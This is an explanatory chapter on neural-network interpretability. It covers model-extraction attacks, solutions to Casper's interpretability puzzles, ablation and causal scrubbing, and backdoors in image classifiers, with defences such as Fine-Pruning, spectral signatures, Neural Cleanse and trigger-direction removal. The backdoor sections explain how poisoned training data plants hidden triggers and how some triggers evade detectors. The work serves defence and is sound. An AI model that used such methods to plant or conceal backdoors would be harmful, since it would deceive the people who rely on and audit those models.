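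Near-duplicate units are another obstacle. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) points out that if two units' weights can be arbitrarily similar, no fixed number of queries is enough to recover both. For deep networks, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the network's function determines the weights up to order and positive scale. It also constructs settings where the weights can vary without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute it. Superfluous units like h4 are therefore not the only source of ambiguity.

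Recent attacks work even when the network returns only a label, such as "cat", and no scores. The main difficulty has been recovering the signs. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 512 signs in an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 units, but assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding layers and the unsigned weights of the layer under attack. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the whole process from labels alone on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

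## An image classifier with a secret labelling rule

Finding h3 was not a fair test, because we had written the network ourselves. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, set two puzzles whose solvers would not have that advantage. For each puzzle, they were given a trained network and had to work out the rule behind its training labels. Casper thought interpretability researchers too often picked networks and tasks that suited their methods, and wanted to see how they would do on problems someone else had picked. Casper describes the results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

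The first puzzle used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Casper ignored the digits' values, labelled about half the images 0 and the rest 1 by an undisclosed rule, and trained a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small templates at every position in an image) on these labels. Solvers got the network and the images but not the labels. They were also told that the rule could be stated in one sentence, that the network classified 95.58% of test images correctly, and that one image, a handwritten 1, might help.

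Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on the puzzle at a hackathon, and Heimersheim posted their solution that May in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023). They focused on the last hidden layer, which has 200 units. Two convolutional layers reduce each image to 400 numbers, which feed into these units, and the units feed into two outputs, one for each label.

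### Two ways to get the label 1

The network predicts the label with the larger output, so only the difference between the two outputs matters. Each of the 200 units has one outgoing weight to each output, and subtracting the weight to output 0 from the weight to output 1 shows how strongly the unit pushes towards label 1. This difference plays the same role as the single outgoing weight in the worked example. Every unit that mattered pushed towards label 1 when active, which suggested that 0 was the default.

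Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The activations of the 200 units on one image make up a point in 200 dimensions, but two directions captured roughly 90% of the variation between images. Plotted along those two directions, the images formed a V, with the images the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms.

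There seemed to be two separate ways to get the label 1, which a simple ranking of units could easily have hidden. By the solvers' final count, about 17,000 images were on one arm, 14,000 on the other and 29,000 at the corner. A perfect detector for the first arm would be active on all 17,000 of its images and equally inactive on everything else. It would respond to only 55% of the images labelled 1 and give the rest the same activation as the images labelled 0, so its AUC would be 0.55 + 0.45/2, or about 0.77. A unit that responded noisily to both arms could score higher.

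### Images that maximise a unit

The next step was to find out what the units responded to. These units are too deep for their incoming weights to form a picture, so the solvers used activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the basic version, which repeats the update

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation, ∂a/∂x lists how quickly a rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes. For an active first-layer unit, every step adds more of the same template. A deeper unit's best direction varies from image to image, so the update recalculates it at every step. The search can still stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

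*Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017) calls the results idealised examples. They can be misleading, and the image with the highest activation isn't always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model of brain responses. Across several runs that maximised the predicted response of a brain area associated with faces, the run with the highest activation did not produce the most recognisable face. The paper recommends looking at several runs and warns that the search finds patterns more extreme than anything in natural data.

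Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first made images that maximised whole directions, including the two arms of the V, but these images weren't very clear. They then made an image for each of the 200 units. Many of these showed a shape like a 1, either bright on dark or dark on bright. The units with these two types of image were the ones that dominated the two arms.

The solvers therefore plotted the clue image, which was the furthest point along one arm. The furthest image on the other arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't help. They then tried the negative of the clue, with bright and dark swapped, and it lined up exactly with the second arm. They eventually counted 48 units that detect the clue ("clue units" below), 31 that detect its negative ("anti units") and 121 dead units with no useful role.

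### From the two templates to Casper's rule

To turn this into a rule, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed a measure of similarity. After some trial and error they settled on

S = Σ x(c − 0.5)

where x is the brightness of a pixel in the image, c is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, and the sum runs over all the pixels. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background. A bright pixel therefore adds to S if it falls on the clue's stroke and subtracts from S if it falls elsewhere. The solvers' rule gives an image the label 0 if S is between −17,305 and −7,762, and the label 1 if S is higher or lower than that. This also explains the handwritten 0 at the end of the second arm, since a large, thick 0 has plenty of bright pixels away from the stroke of a 1.

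Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance, which is the sum over all pixels of |x − c|. Images at a small or large distance from the clue got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. This looks like a different rule, but for a black-and-white clue it is the same one. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1:

- where c = 0, |x − c| is x;
- where c = 1, |x − c| is 1 − x.

The single expression c − 2x(c − 0.5) gives the right answer in both cases. Adding it up over all the pixels gives

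Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2 Σ x(c − 0.5) = Σc − 2S

The first term is the number of bright pixels in the clue, which is the same for every image, so the distance falls steadily as S rises. A medium distance corresponds to a medium S. For example, with the four-pixel clue (1, 1, 0, 0), the image (1, 0, 1, 0) has S = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a distance of 2. The image (0, 0, 1, 1) has S = −1 and a distance of 2 + 2 = 4.

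The thresholds make sense if the images had brightness values from 0 to 255 and the clue had values from 0 to 1. Dividing the thresholds by 255 gives −67.9 and −30.4, so an image gets the label 0 if its distance from the clue exceeds the clue's number of bright pixels by between about 61 and 136. Real MNIST strokes have grey edges, where the identity is only approximate.

The same algebra explains why the network had two groups of detectors. At each pixel, the distance to the clue and the distance to its negative add up to 1, so an image far from the clue is close to the negative. The network could therefore detect "small or large distance" with two sets of templates, one matching the clue and the other matching its negative.

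The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The network made some errors, so Casper's true rule would match it on only 95.58% of test images, and 96.2% is about as high as we could expect a correct answer to score. Casper confirmed the solution.

### Why zero ablation misled

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still had to check that the two groups of units caused the labels. They expected that setting the anti units to zero would stop the network from recognising the negative. Instead, the network labelled almost every image 1.

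The reason was that zero was not the anti units' "off" value. On images that didn't resemble the negative, these units had a baseline below zero, which held the output difference down. Setting them to zero removed that downward push and so had much the same effect as switching them partly on. (A ReLU would normally prevent negative activations, and the post lists one between these units and the outputs, so it is unclear where exactly the negative values arose.)

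As an invented example, suppose the output difference is 2 plus the contributions of the two groups, and the label is 1 when this difference is positive.

| Image resembles | Clue units | Anti units | Normal total | Total with anti units at zero | Total with anti units at their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 | −3 (label 0) | 2 (label 1) | −3 (label 0) |
| The clue | 8 | −5 | 5 (label 1) | 10 (label 1) | 5 (label 1) |
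| The negative | 0 | 3 | 5 (label 1) | 2 (label 1) | −3 (label 0) |

Setting the anti units to zero changes the labels only of images that the units don't detect, while images of the negative keep their label. Someone who trusted this result would conclude that the anti units stop ordinary images from being labelled class 1, and would miss what the units detect.

The solvers switched to minimum ablation, and the results then matched the hypothesis. They divided the images into those closer to the clue and those closer to the negative. Ablating the anti units reduced accuracy to about 50% on images closer to the negative and barely affected the others. Ablating the clue units did the opposite, and ablating both sets ruined performance on all images. The 50% accuracy probably doesn't mean the network was guessing, because about half the images in each group belonged to class 0, and a network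 that had lost the relevant detectors and labelled the whole group 0 would also score about 50%.

Minimum ablation worked because these units rise above their baseline when they detect something. It would fail for a unit that drops instead, because its minimum would be the value that signals a detection most strongly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation as another alternative to zero. This method uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

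Non-zero baselines also matter in some language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled units involved in grammar, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to their mean. In five of the seven models, the drops in performance from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999), because the average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

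### Causal scrubbing

The ablations showed that both groups of units mattered. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also claimed that 121 units carried nothing useful, and that the others conveyed only S about an image. Heimersheim tested these claims together, using causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

Any hypothesis about a network implies that certain changes should not affect its behaviour. If a unit conveys only whether an image resembles the clue, we can replace its activation with its activation on any other image that gives the same answer. If a unit conveys nothing relevant, we can use its activation on a random image. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the hypothesis allows at once and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the method intervenes on every connection in the network,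 including those inside the proposed circuit.

For the image classifier, the test on one image went as follows:

1. Calculate S and decide whether the image resembles the clue, the negative or neither.
2. Replace the activations of the 121 dead units with their activations on random images.
3. If the image resembles the clue, replace the clue units' activations with those from another image with a similar S. If it doesn't, take them from a random image that doesn't resemble the clue either.
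4. Do the same for the anti units, using resemblance to the negative.
5. Calculate the outputs from the replaced activations and check whether the label has changed.

Between 93% and 94% of labels stayed the same when the replacement images differed in S by no more than about 1%. With looser matching, fewer than 93% did. Since the two labels are about equally common, a hypothesis unrelated to how the network works would have preserved about half. The remaining 6% or so of the network's behaviour did not fit the hypothesis.

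Redwood Research preferred to replace a unit's activations with real ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or means, because a constant can hide the unit's role. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a backup module that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main module then has almost no effect, but replacing its activations with those from the wrong input causes errors, which shows that the network was using it.

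Even when the score is good, causal scrubbing can't show which of two features a unit detects if they always occur together in the dataset. Redwood Research's original version allows replacements only between inputs that agree exactly, which is awkward for a continuous quantity like S, so Heimersheim used a tolerance. Because all the replacements were in the 200-unit layer, the test doesn't show how the convolutional layers calculate the similarity.

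Few explanations have done this well. Redwood Research's own full explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance recovered 72% of performance, measured on a somewhat different scale. One of the method's creators later wrote that such results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and suspected that others were slow to adopt the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

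### What made this network easy

Almost everything the solvers needed was in one layer next to the output, where each unit's effect can be read from its outgoing weights. The rule compared the whole image with a template, which a weighted sum can do directly. The solvers also had all the images and could get the network's label for each one, which gave them tens of thousands of examples of both labels. Someone looking for a secret trigger, by contrast, may have no flagged inputs.

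Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also had the clue. Casper regretted giving it, because one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network, just by experimenting with its inputs and outputs. But Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have managed without it. They were experienced, and estimated that each puzzle took them about 24 working hours.

The network's small size doesn't explain their success. Anthropic researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that the hidden units of small networks trained on the ordinary digit labels seemed inscrutable, and they eventually moved on to language models. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents models that remained uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the last two layers of Casper's network alone have more than 80,000.

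### The companion puzzle

Casper's second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. The secret rule kept a running score z, starting from zero:

- add 3 if x² is less than 200√y;
- subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x;
- round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result;
- add 5.5 if y is less than 133 − x and z is below −3.

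The answer was 1 if z ended at zero or more. Nobody recovered this rule from the network, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained the mechanism in their second post, also called *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. Two directions in the residual stream each held a score, which was the sum of one number that depended on x and another that depended on y. The transformer answered 1 when both scores passed their thresholds, and the MLP did little more than combine the two conditions. Under causal scrubbing, the transformer still gave the correct answer for 94.1% of inputs, compared with 98.6% normally.

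They could find no formula for the numbers that made up the scores. They concluded that the transformer had memorised the pattern of answers in compressed form and filled the gaps from nearby examples, rather than learning Casper's rule. Casper accepted the puzzle as solved "with an asterisk", and took the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally learn tidy programs that we can recover.

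Another researcher later spent about a month on the same transformer and disagreed. If we arrange the answers in a grid with one row for each x, every row is all 0s or all 1s, or it switches once or twice as y increases. The researcher argued that the transformer learns which of these patterns each row follows and roughly where the switches are. Four of the 1,024 MLP neurons, added together, reproduced 98.7% of the transformer's answers. The first solution had treated the attention heads as mostly noise, because fixing all eight at their average behaviour preserved 92.9% of answers. Leaving one head free raised the figure to 97.1%, and the researcher thought this head carried information about y.

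The researcher pointed out that if this account is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing gave a high score to a wrong explanation. But the two accounts may be partly compatible, because the transformer could learn the row patterns and still rely on memorised examples to place the switches. The researcher also set the weights of a similar transformer by hand to follow the row patterns, and it reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. This shows that a transformer can work this way, although the trained one may not.

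## Backdoored image classifiers

Unlike Casper's rule, a backdoor has no visible effect on ordinary images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted triggers in two image classifiers and then looked for the units responsible for the backdoors.

BadNets put backdoors in image classifiers by adding marked and relabelled copies of some images to the training data. The first classifier read handwritten digits, and the trigger was a small bright mark in the bottom right corner. In one version, the network was trained to classify a marked digit as the next digit up, and it failed to do so on only 0.56% of marked digits. Its error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without a backdoor, so testing it on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor.

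The second classifier found traffic signs in photographs and sorted them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

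Because the researchers knew the trigger, they could compare images with and without it. They averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer over each group of images and subtracted one average from the other. In a version of the traffic-sign network that gave signs with the trigger a random wrong label, three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other units.

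The first layer was less consistent, with templates that seemed dedicated to the trigger in the digit networks but not in the traffic-sign networks. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because traffic signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. Someone inspecting the first-layer weights might therefore have spotted the mark on the digits but not the yellow square on the traffic signs.

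They also intervened on the three groups. After they retrained the network's later layers on unmarked Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of unmarked signs and 61.6% of marked ones correctly. Multiplying the incoming weights of the trigger units by 10 lowered these figures to 71.3% and 49.7%. The larger drop on marked signs is evidence that the units were causal. The smaller drop on unmarked signs suggests that the units weren't completely inactive on them.

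### Defences without labelled triggers

A defender usually can't repeat that comparison, because it requires flagged images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defence that uses only the trained network and some normal images. The defence records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer on the normal images, then removes units one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. It then briefly trains the remaining network on normal images, which is called fine-tuning.

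The reasoning is that a trigger detector should be inactive when there is no trigger. In the four-unit network, h3 has the lowest average activation on normal inputs, so this method would remove it first without using any flagged inputs. But inactivity is weak evidence that a unit detects the trigger, because units that do nothing are also inactive. In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor kept working until they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units.

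The experiments used a face classifier with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit classifier with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign classifier with a Post-it note. The table gives the attack success rate, roughly the share of flagged inputs on which the backdoor works.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
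| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails because training does not change the weights of a unit that is inactive on every training example. The combination lowered accuracy on normal inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figure stayed high partly because any wrong label counted as a success there.

Other defences assume that the defender has the training data, including the flagged examples, but doesn't know which ones they are. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker get the same label for different reasons, which should be visible in the activations. Their method has four steps:

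1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations on every training example.
2. Group the examples by the label the network gives them, and compress each group's activations to a few dimensions.
3. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either half consists of flagged examples.

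The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even when no one has tampered with the data. The clusters' relative sizes are one clue, because untouched classes tended to split about evenly. Another test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies the images left out. If those images are labeled as speed-limit signs but the new network classifies most of them as stop signs, someone has probably changed their labels.

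In data on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put the flagged examples in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. The defender can then look at the suspect cluster. In the traffic-sign data, the cluster's average image was a stop sign with a note stuck on it, which revealed the trigger without anyone inspecting the network's weights.

This depends on the two groups being well separated. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the groups are not well separated when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clustering also failed in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which looked for patterns that act like triggers in networks nobody had tampered with. Image sets containing such patterns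 produced clusters no more distinct than those from clean sets.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of data, together with an upper limit on the number of flagged examples. For each label, they find the direction v along which the activations vary most, and give example i the score

τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

where aᵢ is the example's list of activations and ā is the average for that label. They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the upper limit, and train a new network on the rest.

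To see why this could work, suppose 5% of the examples with a label are flagged and the averages of the two groups are 10 units apart. Mixing the groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the line between the averages. If the activations otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction, that line is the leading direction. It matches the difference of means but can be found without knowing which examples are flagged. A typical normal example lies 0.5 from the overall average along this line and scores 0.25, while a typical flagged example lies 9.5 away and scores about 90. If the normal examples vary more in some other direction, the method finds that direction instead.

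In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 images with the trigger were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After the suspect images were removed and the network was retrained, it mislabelled images with the trigger at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, so the method relies on the network to amplify the trigger. Researchers are still tuning the method, most recently for models that process computer code, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

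### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender with only a network and some normal images can also try to construct flagged images. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed searching for the smallest patch that sends every image to one class. They write a patched image as

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

where x is the original image, Δ holds the colours of the patch, and m is a mask that runs from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). For each label, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

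error in reaching the label + λ × (sum of m)

and adjusts λ so that the patch still works on more than 99% of images. Making a stop sign look like some other sign normally means changing much of the image. If a backdoor leads to that label, a small patch is enough.

The final step is to find any label with an unusually small patch. Suppose five labels need patches of size 80, 90, 100, 110 and 15. The median is 90, the distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 75, and the median of those distances is 10. Dividing each distance by 1.4826 × 10 gives the last label an anomaly index of about 5.1. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat small patches with an index above 2 as suspicious. All six of their backdoored networks scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. However, in a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

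The reconstructed patch often differs from the original trigger. In four networks with a white square as the trigger, the search found a patch in the right place, though sometimes much smaller (171 pixels instead of 576 in one face classifier). In two face classifiers whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular units, the patch was in the wrong place and less than a fifth of the size. Similarly, in the worked example, (1, 0, 2, 0) was not the true trigger but produced the same output.

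This matters if someone uses the reconstruction to find the responsible units. In one of those two classifiers, Wang, Yao and colleagues removed the 30% of units that responded most to the reconstructed patch. The patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

The search also assumes that the trigger is small. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the test stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14. Some triggers are changes to the whole image, such as a photographic filter or a slight warp. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore moved part of the search from the pixels to the activations.

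They noticed that when a trigger is present, certain units in the last convolutional layer take nearly the same values whatever else the image contains. Flagged images therefore lie close to a flat surface in the space of activations, which the paper calls a hyperplane. (If several units are fixed, the surface is strictly an intersection of hyperplanes.) Their method, FeatureRE, looks for such a surface and for a way of changing images that leads to it. It trains a small network to alter normal images and selects a set of units, subject to these conditions:

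- the altered images stay close to the originals;
- the selected units have nearly constant activations on the altered images;
- the selected units make up no more than about 5% of the layer;
- copying their average activations into runs on normal images produces the target label.

The last condition is activation patching, except that the search has to construct the run whose activations it copies. If the copied values succeed more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. The method needs ten normal images per class.

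Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with older reconstruction methods, including ABS and K-arm, on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each type of trigger, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Trigger | ABS | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Image filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warp | 78% | 73% | 93% |
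| Pattern that changes with the image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

The older methods were about as good on patch triggers and much worse on all other types. Reversing the signs of the selected units' activations also disabled the backdoors, lowering the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% with little effect on accuracy. This shows that the units helped cause the backdoor behavior, in addition to having distinctive activations.

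### Whether a backdoor has its own units

Fine-Pruning and FeatureRE both assume that a backdoor uses units that do little else. The three groups of units in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network fit this assumption, but other results are less clear.

Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked the units in the second-to-last layer by how differently each responded to normal images and images with a trigger. In a network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign, the backdoor still worked when they set every unit in the layer except the top 1% to zero. But they had to remove close to 30% of the units to stop it, which lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The top units were therefore sufficient for the backdoor but not necessary, as in the either-or circuit described earlier.

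How easily a backdoor can be separated from normal processing can also depend on the layer. The second-to-last layer of the classifier with 1,283 faces has only 160 units, and removing enough of them to stop the backdoor reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. In the last convolutional layer, removing at most 8% of the units stopped the same backdoor, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

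Someone can also build a backdoor without separate units for its trigger. FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65% on networks designed to break its assumption. A trigger that shares all its units with other features may still have its own direction, as the yellow square did in the two-unit example of superposition.

### A trigger direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for such directions. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and its final contents determine the label. The study used publicly available backdoored models with 12 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet. Flagged images made up 1%, 5% or 10% of their training data.

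The researchers knew the triggers, so they could build matched pairs and average the difference in activations at each layer. They calculated one direction from the CLS token alone and another from all the tokens together.

They then tested the directions on the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. Adding the all-token direction to normal images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class, and subtracting it from flagged images restored the correct label for 53.8%. The CLS direction was weaker, at 67.6% and 21.3%. The researchers did not tune the steering strength, so these figures probably understate how well steering can work.

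A second test removed a direction r from the model's weights. The researchers changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

For r of length 1, this subtracts the component of the matrix's output along r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the original output is (2, 1), the output has a component of 2 along r, and subtracting 2r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. The model can then no longer write anything in that direction.

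Across the 33 models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on normal images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, and the models labelled 64.7% of flagged images correctly. The main exception was a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, which still worked 53.9% of the time in one CIFAR-100 model.

Overall accuracy can hide damage, however. With 100 classes, a model could misclassify every image of one class and lose only about one percentage point. The detailed results also give recall (the share of genuine images of a class that the model recognises), apparently for the attacker's target class. Removing the direction cut recall from 75% to 14% in one CIFAR-100 model with a warping trigger, and from 91% to 70% in a model with a patch trigger. The direction therefore seems to combine "the trigger is present" with "the answer is the target class". The researchers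 raise a similar possibility about late layers, where subtracting the direction may simply stop the model from predicting that class.

Steering one layer at a time showed where the trigger information was. The main division was between fixed triggers, which look the same in every image, and subtle ones, which make slight changes throughout the image. The blended trigger covers the whole image but counts as fixed.

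For fixed triggers, the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, because a fixed trigger always affects the same tokens in the same way and the average difference reproduces it well. In those layers the parts of the trigger were still separate, and the CLS direction had almost no effect. The CLS direction became effective fairly suddenly, over two or three layers, once attention had moved the information to the CLS token.

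The subtle triggers began to affect CLS earlier. One of them, an invisible pattern that differs between images, did so at around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. But when a trigger varied from image to image, the all-token direction was less effective in early layers, because averaging blurs a changing pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues think subtle triggers reach CLS sooner because the model can detect them in each patch separately, whereas a fixed trigger requires different detectors at different positions. Two other transformer designs showed a similar contrast between a patch and a warp.

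The researchers also made small changes to normal images to force a wrong label, and compared the resulting changes in activations with the backdoor direction, scoring similarity from −1 to 1. In a CIFAR-100 model with a warping trigger, images that ended up in the attacker's class had a median similarity of 0.87 at the seventh layer, compared with −0.17 for the others. In a model with a patch trigger, the medians were 0.08 and 0.09, respectively. A search for small changes can thus find a subtle trigger by accident, but is unlikely to find a visible patch.

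These differences suggested a test that needs neither images nor the trigger. Each class has a row of output weights, c, which acts as a template for the final CLS token. If a backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, the early layers may already write strongly along that class's template. For each class, the test calculates cᵀW for the output matrices W in the first few layers, counts the entries above a threshold, and checks whether one class has far more than the rest. It takes about a minute per model.

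The test easily detected two subtle triggers, a warp and a reduction in the number of colours. The invisible pattern was often a borderline case, and the test did not work at all for patch triggers. Results also varied with the threshold and the number of layers included. Even when the test succeeds, it reveals the target class but not what the trigger looks like.

### Tracing active paths

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, recovered the trigger itself, though in a much simpler setting. Their network classified records of computer network traffic as benign or malicious. It had 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. One input was the record's highest "time to live", a counter that limits how far a data packet can travel. This value normally ranged from 62 to 64. The researchers set it to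 66 in 1% of the records and labelled them all benign.

The method clusters the contributions of the inputs instead of the activations. On any single input, some ReLU units are active and the rest are zero, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. The contribution of an input is its value times its weight in that sum. In the four-unit network, only the weights on x3 and x4 differ between a normal input and its flagged copy. The inert unit h4 doesn't affect these weights, so it can't affect the clustering.

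The contributions formed two clusters among the records that the network classified as benign. All 3,233 records in the smaller cluster had a time-to-live value of 66, compared with 3 of the 38,642 in the larger one. The time-to-live input also had the largest difference in average contribution between the clusters. The researchers therefore found both the input and its trigger value without knowing in advance which records were flagged.

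To remove the backdoor, the researchers compared the active paths in the two clusters. An active path is a chain of weights from an input through active units to the output. They found the paths typical of the smaller cluster and deleted those paths' first-layer weights from the time-to-live input. This raised the share of malicious records with the trigger that the network detected from 5.19% to 90.91%, while its accuracy on ordinary malicious records fell from 91.34% to 90.91%. A second backdoor, which used two inputs, gave similar results, although its clusters were less distinct.

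Each input in the network traffic data is a named quantity, so a single unusual value is easy to notice. Pixels have no such fixed meaning, and the researchers have not tried the method on images. The method also requires a backdoor with distinct paths and data that contains the trigger. It cannot distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental correlation in the training data, so someone who understands network traffic still has to judge whether a value of 66 is suspicious.

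## Recovering secret inputs from memorised strings and a hash check

Høyheim and colleagues could name the trigger because one labelled input had taken an odd value. More often, someone finds a unit that responds to the condition but still has to work out which inputs activate it. For a first-layer unit like h3, the incoming weights are nearly enough to identify those inputs. For deeper units, identifying them can be very hard, even when the detector takes no effort to find.

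### Input directions below the first layer

Consider a unit v in the second layer:

v = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ holds the templates of the first-layer units, one row per unit, and b₁ holds their biases. The weights from those units into v are w₂, and b₂ is v's own bias. Let D(x) be a square grid of numbers that is zero except along its diagonal, where each first-layer unit has a 1 if it is active on the input x and a 0 if it isn't. As long as x doesn't change enough to switch a unit on or off, the weighted sum inside v rises fastest in the direction

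w₂ · D(x) · W₁

The direction is the sum of the active first-layer units' templates, each multiplied by that unit's weight into v. Inactive units contribute nothing, so the direction changes from input to input.

Three units are enough to show the consequences:

- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- v = ReLU(1 − u1 − u2)

At most one of u1 and u2 is above zero, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2. So v is 1 when the inputs are equal and falls to 0 once they are 1 or more apart. If the inputs are bits, v detects whether x1 = x2.

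| Input | Active first-layer unit | Input direction of v |
|---|---|---|
| x1 greater than x2 | u1 | (−1, 1) |
| x1 less than x2 | u2 | (1, −1) |
| x1 equal to x2 | neither | (0, 0) |

Each direction is right where it applies, because lowering the larger input and raising the smaller one brings them closer to equal. But multiplying the weights of the two layers without D(x) adds the contribution of u1's template, (−1, 1), to that of u2's template, (1, −1). The sum is (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that v ignores its inputs.

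No better template exists. Suppose a single unit with weights w1 and w2 and bias b were active on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not on (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first two inputs require b > 0 and w1 + w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. The other two require w1 + b ≤ 0 and w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such unit exists. A single template was a good approximation for Konda's second-layer neuron, but a deeper unit may not have one.

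Following the local direction works in this example. At (3, 0), the weighted sum inside v is −2, and moving along (−1, 1) leads to (1.5, 1.5), where v is 1. The search has to use the weighted sum because v itself is 0 at (3, 0) and everywhere nearby, so it has no slope to follow. The answer also depends on the starting point. From (0, 1), the same procedure ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is also correct.

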